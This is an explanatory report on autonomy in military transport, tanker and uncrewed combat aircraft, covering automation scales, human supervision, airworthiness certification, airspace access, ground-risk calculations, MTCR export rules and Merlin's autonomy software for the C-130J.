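# Autonomy in military transport, tanker and uncrewed combat aircraft, and the rules that govern it

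## What autonomy in an aircraft means, and how it is measured

Autonomy in a military aircraft is the ability of its software to do work that a pilot or another crew member would otherwise do. Air forces have used simple forms of it, such as autopilots, for decades, and several are now developing uncrewed combat jets.

This report covers three kinds of aircraft. Military transports carry troops, vehicles and supplies, usually with two pilots at the controls. Tankers refuel other aircraft in flight so those aircraft can fly farther or stay up longer. Uncrewed combat aircraft carry sensors, jamming equipment or weapons, and people direct them from the ground or from another aircraft.

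Software does some of the same jobs in transport, tanker and uncrewed combat aircraft, such as holding an altitude, following a route and responding to a failing engine. If it does these badly, the aircraft may crash, so rules about flying apply to all of them. Only some carry weapons, and on those the software may also have a part in a decision to kill someone, so rules about the use of force apply as well. Which rules matter for a given aircraft depends on which jobs its software does, and calling the aircraft "autonomous" does little to identify those jobs.

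### Automation, remote piloting and autonomy

*Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a report for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, uses the autopilot to explain the difference between automation and autonomy. A basic autopilot is an example of automation. Once a pilot switches it on, it works out how to move the control surfaces to hold a set altitude, but it won't climb to avoid an oncoming aircraft because its rules don't cover other traffic. An autonomous version would choose an altitude from a permitted range, taking account of weather, fuel and the risk of collision, and would change that choice as conditions changed.

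Remote piloting differs from autonomy because it only concerns where the pilot sits. The pilots and sensor operators of an MQ-9 Reaper, a US armed surveillance drone, often work on another continent. The aircraft sends them sensor data over a long-range link, and they decide what to do and send commands back. One round-the-clock patrol takes roughly 200 people, by Penney and colleagues' count. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a preset script, for example flying a triangular pattern until its fuel runs low and then returning to base. So an aircraft can have no one aboard and still have very little autonomy. An aircraft with a pilot aboard can also have considerable autonomy. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, reports that the F-35 fighter, which has a pilot in the cockpit, has more than eight million lines of code, some of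 which merge the data from its sensors.

There is no agreed definition of autonomy, and the same machine can count as autonomous under one definition but not another. Penney and colleagues at one point tie autonomy to machine learning, meaning software that engineers train on data. The Air Force study treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A system is more autonomous the longer it can pursue a goal under uncertainty, with little or no communication, while compensating for its own faults. The broadest definition comes from the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US defence secretary. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. By that definition, a basic autopilot is autonomous, at least for the job of holding an altitude.

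Flight autonomy is the ability of software to take off, navigate, handle faults and land without a pilot's inputs, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it. How they produced the software matters a great deal for testing, but less for determining who controls what.

### Flying, the mission and the weapon

Mission autonomy is the ability of software to carry out the task of the flight, such as refuelling another aircraft, searching an area or manoeuvring against an opponent. Weapons control is part of the mission, but it should be treated separately because mistakes with weapons harm different people and fall under different rules. For a transport, the mission is mostly the flight itself. A tanker must also pass fuel to an aircraft a few metres away. A combat aircraft may combine flight, mission and weapons control, and its software may perform one of these functions on its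 own and have no role in another.

A Defense Science Board task force argued against treating a vehicle's autonomy separately from the autonomy of its mission. It said the separation is at odds with what has worked in artificial intelligence, where the same programming and test methods serve both, and that it makes developers reinvent things. This seems right as advice to people who write software. But the split is still useful for oversight, because the same code can steer an aircraft to a runway and to a target, and an error has different consequences in each case.

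Each function can then be classified by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it performs the function. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can stop it in time.

Writers often apply these terms to a whole aircraft, which causes confusion. Penney and colleagues describe remotely piloted aircraft as having humans in the loop. They say that future uncrewed wingmen will have humans on the loop, with a pilot in a nearby fighter directing them only as necessary, but that humans will consent to any use of weapons. The wingman would then have a human on the loop for its flying and in the loop for its weapons at the same time. *Autonomous Horizons* makes a similar distinction. It foresees many functions running at anything from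 fully manual to fully autonomous, but calls human decision-making "a fundamental requirement" for the use of force.

### Two scales

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten ways in which a human and a computer can divide a decision.

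| Level | Who does what | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides everything, then hands the job to the computer to carry out | In the loop |
| 2 | The computer helps by setting out the options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer sets out options and suggests one | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | In the loop |
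| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did | Out of the loop |
| 8 | As 7, but it tells the human only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | As 7, but the computer determines whether the human should know | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | Out of the loop |

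The right-hand column is a later interpretation, but it fits the levels closely. The important steps are from 5 to 6, where the human's silence starts to count as consent, and from 6 to 7, where the human learns of the action only after it is over. Above 7, the levels differ mainly in what the system tells the human.

Penney and colleagues built their scale specifically for uncrewed military aircraft. They couldn't use the US military's official categories, which sort uncrewed aircraft into five groups by weight, altitude and speed, regardless of their software. They adapted the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, changing the design because a car only has to get somewhere safely and doesn't cooperate with other cars. Their framework rates three categories of function separately. Core covers flying the aircraft ("aviate") and deciding where it goes ("navigate").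 Mission covers sensors, tactics and weapons. Teaming covers work with other aircraft, such as keeping formation and sharing data.

Each category gets a level from 1 to 5: low automation (1), partial automation (2), full automation (3), semi-autonomous (4) and autonomous (5). The most important step is from 3 to 4, where the machine takes over most of the decisions from the human. Penney and colleagues distinguish these two levels in three ways. Level 3 software is brittle, meaning that it works only within a narrow set of conditions. It is also deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and it follows a script in which a human has fixed the tasks and their order. Level 4 software works in a wider range of conditions, may respond differently to the same input at different times, and determines how and in what order to do its tasks.

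In one example, an uncrewed aircraft intercepts an opponent by flying out to one side so that it has room to turn in behind. If the opponent turns towards it early, a level 3 aircraft's programmed turn no longer fits the geometry, so it flies straight on and gives the opponent the chance to attack. A level 4 aircraft starts its turn sooner, climbs or dives to gain room, or switches to another tactic. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how the aircraft handles surprises such as an engine failure or a threat it can't identify. A level 4 aircraft works through a checklist or asks a human for help, while a level 5 aircraft diagnoses the problem, finds a course of action and can propose it to its human flight lead for approval.

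The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is less clear than it looks. Penney and colleagues concede that dozens of deterministic processes, fed by hundreds of changing variables, can be as hard to predict as the bounce of an American football. A system built from enough scripts may therefore pass the level 4 test of unpredictability but fail the others.

Two of their sorting decisions also matter for tankers and uncrewed combat aircraft. They put aerial refuelling under Core, as a form of navigation relative to another aircraft, although refuelling is a tanker's main purpose and belongs under Mission. They also put weapons in the same category as sensors, so a single Mission rating has to cover both pointing a camera and firing a missile. At the top of the Teaming category, they imagine a wingman that "takes its own shots", which is hard to reconcile with their assurance that humans will consent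 to every use of weapons.

Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe who has final authority, while the Mitchell levels mostly describe how well the software adapts. A higher level on one scale often doesn't come with a higher level on the other.

### Why one level for a whole aircraft misleads

By 2012 the Pentagon had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy", and the Defense Science Board advised it to drop the idea. Part of the trouble was that military planners had misread Sheridan's levels as a development roadmap, as though a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission and engineers should move it to a higher one. Sheridan had wanted a vocabulary for describing how a human and a computer were interacting at a given moment.

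The Board argued mainly that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of labour between human and computer, which can also change from one phase of the flight to the next. An aircraft is then at several levels at once, and no single level describes the whole aircraft. The Board also thought the ladder did practical harm by drawing attention to the computer and away from the people working with it, and by producing brittle designs whose gaps extra staff had to fill.

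The Board wanted designers to ask three questions about each system instead of using levels: which people the software serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere. For instance, software tuned to perform best in familiar situations tends to cope worse with unfamiliar ones.

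The Mitchell framework partly answers this criticism. It gives separate ratings and allows for an aircraft's behaviour to change during a mission. In one illustration, a notional aircraft has level 4 for Core, level 2 for Mission and level 1 for Teaming. But each rating is still a level on a numbered scale. In a slide briefing on the framework, Penney and colleagues apply it to a notional "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra missiles for a fighter pilot, and remark that level 4 navigation may be faster to develop than level 3. If so, a higher number doesn't reliably mean a harder engineering problem.

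This example shows what gets lost. An imaginary remotely piloted aircraft lands itself but needs a human for every weapon release. The ratings below are illustrative, and another person might set one or two of them a level higher or lower.

| Function | Software's part | Person's part | Sheridan–Verplank (1–10) | Mitchell (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Flies the approach and touches down | Watches, can break off the landing | 6 | 3 |
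| Route | Follows the waypoints | Plans the route and loads it | 1 | 1 |
| Lost link | Circles, then flies home | None until the link returns | 7 | 3 |
| Search | Marks possible objects of interest in the camera picture | Chooses what to examine | 2 | 2 |
| Weapon release | Aims and releases on command | Selects the target and orders each release | 1 | 1 |

The average on the Mitchell scale is 2, "partial automation", although averaging is dubious because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the ratings for landing and weapon release were swapped, a pilot would land the aircraft by hand, and the software would release weapons by following a script while a person merely watched. The average would still be 2, and the average on the other scale would still be 3.4. Defence ministries would nevertheless treat the two aircraft differently, because an error by the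 landing software in the first would destroy the aircraft and perhaps kill people on the ground, while an error by the weapon software in the second may kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

Taking the highest rating instead of the average doesn't help. The highest rating in the table is the 7 for a lost link, when no human can intervene. But the software then just follows a script, which is one of the simplest things the aircraft does, so a high rating doesn't mean the software is sophisticated.

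Even the entry for weapon release doesn't show what the human does. The aircraft "needs a human for every release" both at level 1, where a person finds the target and gives the order, and at level 5, where the software picks the target and waits for approval. At level 5 the person is checking a machine's proposal, possibly in a hurry, which is a different task and can go wrong in different ways.

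### The trouble with supervising

A person on the loop is a safeguard only if they can notice a problem and act on it in time. People are rather bad at this when automation does most of the work. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described the spread of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Operators who monitor an automated aircraft can lose what specialists call situation awareness. The U.S. Air Force study divides it into three levels: having the data, understanding what the data mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. Someone who has watched an aircraft fly normally for hours may still have the first but lack the other two. When the automation fails, this person has to notice the problem, reconstruct what the software was doing, choose a response and carry it out. On a remotely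 piloted aircraft, the data link adds a delay in both directions. If all this takes longer than the time left before the aircraft hits the ground or the missile hits its target, the operator cannot intervene in time, even if the system is officially described as having a human on the loop.

Brittle automation also tends to fail at a bad time. Level 3 software copes until conditions leave its narrow envelope, and then a human has to take over in a very unusual situation, after a long stretch of not flying the aircraft. More adaptable software should need rescue less often, but its supervisor would get less practice. The supervisor would also find it harder to tell a fault from an unusual but sound decision, since such software may respond to the same situation in two different ways. This last difficulty is an inference from how Penney and colleagues describe levels 4 and 5, and nobody has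 measured it on these aircraft, as far as published reports show.

Besides reducing awareness, complex automation can increase the mental work of dealing with it, according to *Autonomous Horizons*, which draws on some four decades of research and experience. The report adds that decision aids often make people slower without making them more accurate, and that operators find it hard to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. With weapons, then, a person who approves a machine's suggestions isn't necessarily faster or more accurate than one who works alone. The Defense Science Board also linked more autonomous systems to new kinds of failure, and cited deaths from friendly fire.

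One proposed remedy is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tests this idea in experiments with a control task that changes as people work on it. At intermediate levels of automation, the operator still has something to do and so should keep a better picture of what is going on. The Air Force study favors passing control of a function back and forth between human and software as circumstances change. In a few cases, when time is very short or someone is about to die, the software could take control from the human. Systems that recover an aircraft from an imminent collision with the ground already work this way.

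It is uncertain how far laboratory results carry over to a real cockpit or control station. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of automation levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the field should move from constrained, artificial tasks to real operating environments. This is a reason to doubt precise predictions about which level of automation is best, but it does not support the assumption that a supervisor will step in on time.

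### Three layers of rules, and a profile

Three layers of oversight apply to these aircraft. For flight safety, a responsible authority must find the aircraft airworthy, meaning safe to fly, and someone must decide where it may fly. Weapons policy sets a state's own limits on what software may do in the use of force. In the United States, the main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. International humanitarian law limits how states fight armed conflicts and protects people who take no part in them, whatever mix of humans and software operates the weapon.

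No single number can describe an aircraft, so the account of each aircraft below ends with a short profile. It lists who controls the flight, the mission task and any weapon, followed by the worst credible failure and the rules that apply. The profile for the imaginary aircraft in the table would read as follows.

- Control: software lands the aircraft while a pilot watches, and flies it home alone if the link fails; a remote crew plans the route and directs the search; a person selects every target and orders every release.
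- Worst credible failure: the crew attacks the wrong people, perhaps after the software has marked the wrong object. A crash in a populated area comes next.
- Rules: flight safety, weapons policy and international humanitarian law all apply.

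## Airworthiness, airspace and export rules

An unarmed aircraft can still crash into a house or collide with an airliner, and a foreign buyer may be able to turn it into a weapon. States address these dangers with airworthiness, airspace and export rules.

### The Chicago Convention

The basic treaty on international flight is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, negotiated in Chicago in 1944. Under Article 3, it applies only to civil aircraft, not to "state aircraft", which are those used in military, customs or police services. The classification depends on use, so an airliner that an air force buys and flies as a troop transport becomes a state aircraft.

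Article 3 still bars state aircraft from flying over another state's territory, or landing there, without that state's authorisation. It also requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write regulations for their state aircraft. Maluf-Mas (2025) describes due regard as the only thing the civil system requires of state aircraft in international airspace. Article 3 does not limit the duty to international airspace, but over the high seas there is no territorial state to impose rules of its own.

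The due regard rule does not specify a method of compliance, so each state has to set its own. The Pentagon's instructions for international airspace give military crews several ways to comply when they depart from civil procedures. In broad terms, they can fly in weather clear enough to see other traffic, stay in contact with a radar station monitoring the area, use their own radar, or stay out of controlled airspace. The clear-weather option is of little use to an uncrewed aircraft unless its sensors can detect other traffic.

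Article 8, on pilotless aircraft, bars an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" from flying without one over another state's territory unless that state gives special authorisation. It also requires states to control such flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) takes "pilotless" to mean that no pilot-in-command is on board. The term therefore covers both aircraft flown from the ground, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, and aircraft that fly a programmed mission by themselves. ICAO's assembly endorsed this reading in 2004. An optionally piloted aircraft needs the special authorisation only for flights without a pilot aboard.

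Article 8 adds little for military aircraft, because Article 3 already excludes state aircraft from the Convention and separately requires them to have permission to enter foreign territory, with or without a crew. Article 8 matters more for uncrewed aircraft with civil status, such as commercial freighters. In practice, much the same requirements apply to both: the operator needs permission to cross a border and has to keep clear of civil traffic. Neither article makes these requirements depend on how much the software does.

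### How an air force certifies its own aircraft

Civil rules don't cover state aircraft, so armed forces usually judge the safety of their own. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires every aircraft that the department owns, leases, operates or modifies to be assessed and approved before it flies, except contractors' aircraft that operate as civil aircraft within their civil certification. Under the policy, airworthiness is a property of an "air system configuration", and the system includes the control station, the communications and any weapons as well as the aircraft. A new version of the flight software therefore creates a new configuration, even if the airframe is unchanged.

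Engineers take their airworthiness criteria from MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). It covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, with chapters on subjects ranging from structures and engines to software. It includes a chapter on armaments because a falling bomb can endanger the aircraft by hitting its tail, but other rules govern whether the bomb hits the right target. The Department offers the handbook as guidance only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement, so the criteria gain force when officials apply them to a particular aircraft.

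The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), an instruction first issued in 2022, sets out that process in detail:

1. The programme's chief engineer writes a plan that describes the aircraft, its intended use and the evidence to collect. The Technical Airworthiness Authority, a senior engineering official independent of the programme, approves the plan before the service awards a contract.
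2. The chief engineer draws up a "certification basis", which lists the handbook criteria that apply to this aircraft, with a standard and a method of showing compliance for each. The authority approves this too.
3. The programme gathers its evidence and matches it to the criteria in a compliance report. Engineers state where the design complies and where it fails, and what hazard each failure creates.
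4. The authority's own specialists check the report, make their own findings and propose operating limits.
5. For each remaining hazard, the programme manager either removes it or gets a responsible official to accept the risk in writing. "Serious" risks first go to the Technical Airworthiness Authority for review. "High" risks also go to the general who commands Air Force Materiel Command.
6. The authority issues an approval. A Military Type Certificate is for a design that substantially complies, usually with only low or medium risks left. A Military Flight Release is for a riskier design, runs for a limited time and suits temporary work such as flight tests.

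The programme manager then certifies each individual aircraft as matching the approved design.

The Air Force replaced this instruction on 30 June 2025, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Airworthiness* (2025). The main principles remain in the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), a policy directive issued that April: approval before the first flight, and an airworthiness office independent enough of the programme to be objective.

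Step 5 makes the system distinctively military because it lets an air force knowingly fly an aircraft that fails some criteria, provided the right person has accepted the danger. For uncrewed aircraft, the Department of Defense allows officials to leave out the risk to aircrew, but they must still count the risk to people on the ground, property and the environment. A mishap is classed as "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, so losing a $20 million uncrewed jet in an empty desert falls in the same category as a crash that kills people on the ground. Officials therefore have to look at the hazard behind the label.

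In 2024 the Air Force reduced how often senior acquisition officials accept risk. Major programmes used to return to them repeatedly during testing. Now the officials accept a programme's inherent design risks once, before the first flight, and the test organisation manages the risks of the tests. The Department of the Air Force reported that the T-7A training jet, using part of a related scheme for contractor-owned aircraft, had shortened its timelines for software updates by 77%. Faster updates are valuable for aircraft whose abilities depend mostly on software, but the change gives senior officials fewer occasions to reconsider the risks. A programme must still report a new high risk immediately, and the acquisition chief reviews high risks at least once a year.

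Some aircraft can also fly without going through the full process. Some small uncrewed aircraft can get a flight release based on their flight history and safety procedures, without a full design review, if the Air Force Test Center finds a compelling military need. Commanders may also fly missions with "prudent risk mitigation measures" when a timely assessment isn't feasible. The office that checks the aircraft, even if independent of the programme, belongs to the same service that wants to fly it, an arrangement with no equivalent at a civil airline.

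### Civil-derived aircraft and NATO's standard

Many transports and tankers begin as civil designs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, does part of their airworthiness assessment. The Air Force must obtain and keep FAA type certification for those that mainly carry passengers, and "to the maximum extent practical" for its other civil-derived aircraft. It then assesses any intended military use that the FAA approval doesn't cover, such as flying a freighter a few metres behind a tanker.

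STANAG 4671 is a NATO airworthiness standard for uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft with a take-off weight between 150 kg and 20,000 kg that are meant to fly regularly outside reserved airspace. NATO based it on European civil rules for light aeroplanes and added requirements for features they lack, such as a control station and a command link. A common standard helps allies accept each other's certifications. The first edition did not cover collision avoidance, the release of weapons, or flight in which the aircraft's actions are unpredictable to its crew. That last exclusion seems to rule out many aircraft at the less predictable levels 4 and 5 of the Mitchell scale.

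### Why learned software fits badly

Aviation software rules are based on the assumption that engineers know what a program should do before they write it. The main civil standard, DO-178C, requires more checking for software whose failure could do more damage. As the Aerospace Industries Association explains, software whose failure could be catastrophic gets the highest assurance level. At that level, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and show that their tests have exercised the code thoroughly, including each condition on which a decision depends.

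This works well for a rule such as "command a climb if the aircraft is below 150 metres", which takes a few lines of code and can be tested at 149, 150 and 151 metres. It works much less well for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. The network's code is mostly multiplications and additions, and it is the same whether the network is well trained or useless. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no one can trace any single number to a requirement. Testing the network on one image may run almost every line of code but show very little about how well it works in fog.

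The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to programme offices, acknowledges that learned software typically fails some of the handbook's expectations for safety-critical programs, and that ordinary tests and analysis may be insufficient to verify it. It groups neural networks with "non-deterministic algorithms", which is slightly misleading because a network frozen after training can give exactly the same output each time it gets the same input. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance the correct output for every input it might receive.

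The Air Force doesn't prohibit learned software in these functions. It advises programme offices to consult its airworthiness specialists early, choose a suitable architecture and tailor the criteria, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. One such architecture is run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from complex software before the aircraft goes outside safe limits. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also discusses monitors of this kind. Much of the safety case then depends on the monitor, so engineers must be able to define "safe" in terms that a simple program can check. This is fairly easy for a minimum altitude but much harder for telling a taxiway from a runway.

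### Getting into shared airspace

An airworthy aircraft also needs access to airspace. In civil airspace, pilots must see and avoid other aircraft, even when air traffic control is also keeping them apart. An uncrewed aircraft can't meet this duty in the usual way.

The simplest solution is to keep other aircraft out. Military test ranges have restricted airspace above them, and similar areas exist off the coast. An experimental jet can spend its whole flight in one of these areas, and if it does something unexpected, there is probably nothing nearby to hit. This is much less useful for a transport, which usually has to cross airspace that airliners also use.

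Outside reserved airspace in the United States, a military operator of uncrewed aircraft generally works under an FAA Certificate of Waiver or Authorization. The certificate specifies where, when and how the aircraft may fly, and what it must do if the command link fails. The FAA may also require precautions such as observers on the ground or a crewed aircraft that follows and watches for traffic. These conditions make up for what the aircraft can't do, but they make routine flying cumbersome, and an uncrewed freighter that needed a crewed escort would still tie up a crew.

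Detect-and-avoid technology is meant to replace the pilot's eyes. Sensors find other aircraft, software predicts their paths, and the remote pilot or the software itself turns the aircraft or makes it climb or descend. The first difficulty is defining how close is too close, because pilots have always judged by eye whether they were "well clear". RTCA, an American standards body, has defined this numerically. For encounters away from airports, its standard uses about 4,000 feet horizontally, 450 feet vertically and a time threshold of 35 seconds. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 200 metres per second close the gap by 7 km in that time. The sensor has to detect aircraft farther away than that, since the remote pilot needs time to decide and the aircraft needs time to turn.

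Aircraft that broadcast their position are easy to detect at such distances, but a glider without a transponder is not, so the uncrewed aircraft may need its own radar. It also needs a plan for losing the command link, because if only the remote pilot can order an avoiding turn, the aircraft cannot make one once the link is lost.

### The FAA's framework for automation

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) proposes a vocabulary for such questions. It covers every kind of aircraft, from drones to airliners, and treats automation as a property of specific tasks, not of the aircraft as a whole. The Defense Science Board made a similar argument about military systems in 2012. The FAA sorts the automation of each task into four categories. The examples in the last column are illustrative and don't come from the FAA.

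| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes | A display that shows the pilot where to steer |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary autopilot |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes | A system that balances the fuel tanks, with manual controls as a backup |
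| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | The flight home after a remote pilot loses the link |

"Autonomous" has a much narrower meaning here than in most military writing. It applies only when the pilot has no means of doing the task, and the automation must then handle all possible operating conditions. On a strict reading, even a simple scripted return by a remotely piloted aircraft falls into this category, the most demanding one. The category reflects how much depends on the software, which is more useful to a safety regulator than how sophisticated the software is.

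The FAA also advises designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", since they can mislead pilots about what a tool can do. Air forces are unlikely to follow this advice soon, because "teaming" is one of the three categories in the Mitchell framework and military planners routinely call uncrewed jets wingmen.

The framework is a starting point for discussion and creates no new certification requirements. It will probably influence military aircraft through designs derived from civil ones. Suppose a manufacturer wants FAA approval for a freighter that can land itself if the pilot falls ill. Under the framework, the manufacturer would have to state which tasks the automation performs, whether the pilot can take them back, and what training the pilot needs. An air force that later buys the freighter would inherit this analysis and could concentrate on the military questions it would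 still have to settle, such as how the automation behaves when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

Under one FAA principle, the rigour of the checks should match the acceptable risk of the operation. The agency applied the same idea in its earlier plan for artificial intelligence. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before passenger airlines use the technology. Where an aircraft flies can therefore matter as much as how reliable it is.

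### A calculation of ground risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much the place matters. The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is

$$E = \lambda \times A \times \rho$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of crashes per flight hour, $A$ is the lethal area of a crash in square kilometres, and $\rho$ is the number of people per square kilometre. The formula treats everyone inside the lethal area as killed and everyone outside it as unharmed.

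Take a fairly reliable aircraft that crashes once in 100,000 hours, with a lethal area of 0.01 square kilometres, or a square 100 metres on each side. It flies over countryside with 50 people per square kilometre:

$$E = 0.00001 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 0.000005$$

That is 5 deaths per million flight hours. Now take a prototype with the same lethal area that crashes ten times as often, once in 10,000 hours, but flies over a test range with 0.01 people per square kilometre:

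$$E = 0.0001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00000001$$

The result is 1 death per 100 million flight hours. The prototype is ten times as likely to crash but poses 1/500 of the risk to people on the ground, because the range is 5,000 times less densely populated. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular aircraft.

The advantage disappears quickly if the prototype leaves the range. Suppose it spends three minutes of each hour over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. The average density below it rises to about 250, and the expected deaths rise to 250 per million hours, which is 25,000 times the figure for the range alone. A rule that keeps the aircraft inside a boundary can therefore improve safety far more than slightly better software can, but whatever enforces the boundary has to be very dependable.

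The crash rate is usually the least certain number. If crashes occur at random at a constant rate, an operator whose aircraft has flown $N$ hours without one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/N$ per hour. To show by flying alone that an aircraft crashes less than once in 100,000 hours, the operator would need about 300,000 hours without a crash, which would take thirty aircraft 20 years if each flew 500 hours a year. A major software update might make much of that record irrelevant, so airworthiness authorities rely heavily on evidence about the design.

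The formula also leaves out people in the air. If the aircraft that crashes once in 100,000 hours were a transport with 100 people aboard, and a crash killed them all, expected deaths aboard would be 1,000 per million hours, or 200 times the deaths on the ground. An air force could therefore reasonably accept new software in an uncrewed jet over a desert but reject it in a troop transport.

### Export controls

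Exports of uncrewed aircraft, but not crewed ones, also fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). This is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It aims to limit the spread of missiles and other uncrewed vehicles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The Missile Technology Control Regime sorts uncrewed aircraft by range and payload, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I covers aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Members should treat any sale of these aircraft with "a strong presumption to deny" and approve one only rarely, and they may not export the factories that make them. Category II includes other uncrewed aircraft with a range of at least 300 km, whatever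 their payload, and governments have more freedom to approve those sales.

Category I covers uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, whether or not they are armed and whether a remote pilot or software flies them. An uncrewed tanker that carries several tonnes of fuel would meet these thresholds, because the same capacity could carry a warhead. A crewed fighter is outside the regime even if it far exceeds both thresholds.

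The United States has twice loosened its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rules. In 2020 the first Trump administration began to treat selected Category I aircraft with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, as examples. The Biden administration kept this policy, which did not cover faster jets. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for uncrewed aircraft much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters, case by case and under its general policy on arms transfers.

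This reinterpretation was unilateral, as Kuramitsu (2025) points out in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. It did not change the regime's thresholds or its presumption of denial, and it doesn't bind the other 34 members. The State Department still decides on each export, American law restricts how buyers may use the equipment and to whom they may transfer it, and officials can check how buyers use it. Shortly after the announcement, the Washington Institute (2025) noted that it was still unclear which aircraft the government would sell and to whom.

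Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones and would especially help the manufacturers General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril. Supporters argue that the old interpretation did not stop anyone from getting large drones and led customers to buy from China and Turkey instead. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls the change modest and argues for more radical reform.

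In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that looser rules for drones could make it easier to justify looser rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Critics have also long feared that a buyer could convert a drone into a cruise missile, although the Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports played down this danger. Van Diepen's objection seems more serious because it doesn't depend on a buyer misusing the aircraft. If the United States can decide by itself that a Category I drone resembles a fighter, another member can make a similar argument for a system it wants to sell.

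## Transport aircraft: from reduced crews to none

Some developers of autonomy for military transports want a large aeroplane to fly with fewer pilots, and others want a helicopter or a small aeroplane to deliver supplies with nobody aboard. These aims raise different safety problems. Removing one pilot makes everyone still on the aircraft more dependent on the software, whereas a flight with no crew puts only the cargo, the aircraft and the people below at risk, unless it is carrying a casualty.

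### Merlin's software for the C-130J

The C-130J Super Hercules is a four-engined turboprop that normally flies with two pilots and a loadmaster, who looks after the cargo. Merlin, a Boston company, is adapting its flight software, Merlin Pilot, to the aircraft for US Special Operations Command. AVweb's *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* notes that the 2024 contract's $105 million value is a ceiling, not money already awarded. The command placed the $8.9 million order in November 2026.

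In an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Merlin Labs*, Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, said the software would control the aircraft, carry out the standard procedures and deal with the surrounding airspace. The pilot would become a mission commander, who might have to direct swarms of other aircraft and decide quickly how to use them.

This plan works only if the pilot can safely stop watching the software or, in the FAA's terms, if the automation is "alternative" rather than "supervised". A pilot who constantly monitors the flying has little attention left for a swarm. If the pilot may look away, the software has to detect its own faults and either handle them or alert the pilot in time. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* describes an Air Force agreement under which Merlin is also studying how software can detect faults, recover from them and adapt when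 the mission changes.

Merlin has said more about what its software perceives on a smaller aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. According to AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, the company says the software can talk to air traffic controllers in ordinary language, plan a route and steer around hazards. It is unclear how much of this will go into the C-130J. When Merlin (2026) announced that the design had passed its main review, it promised less work for the crew "through all phases of flight" but didn't list the sensors or the tasks the crew would keep.

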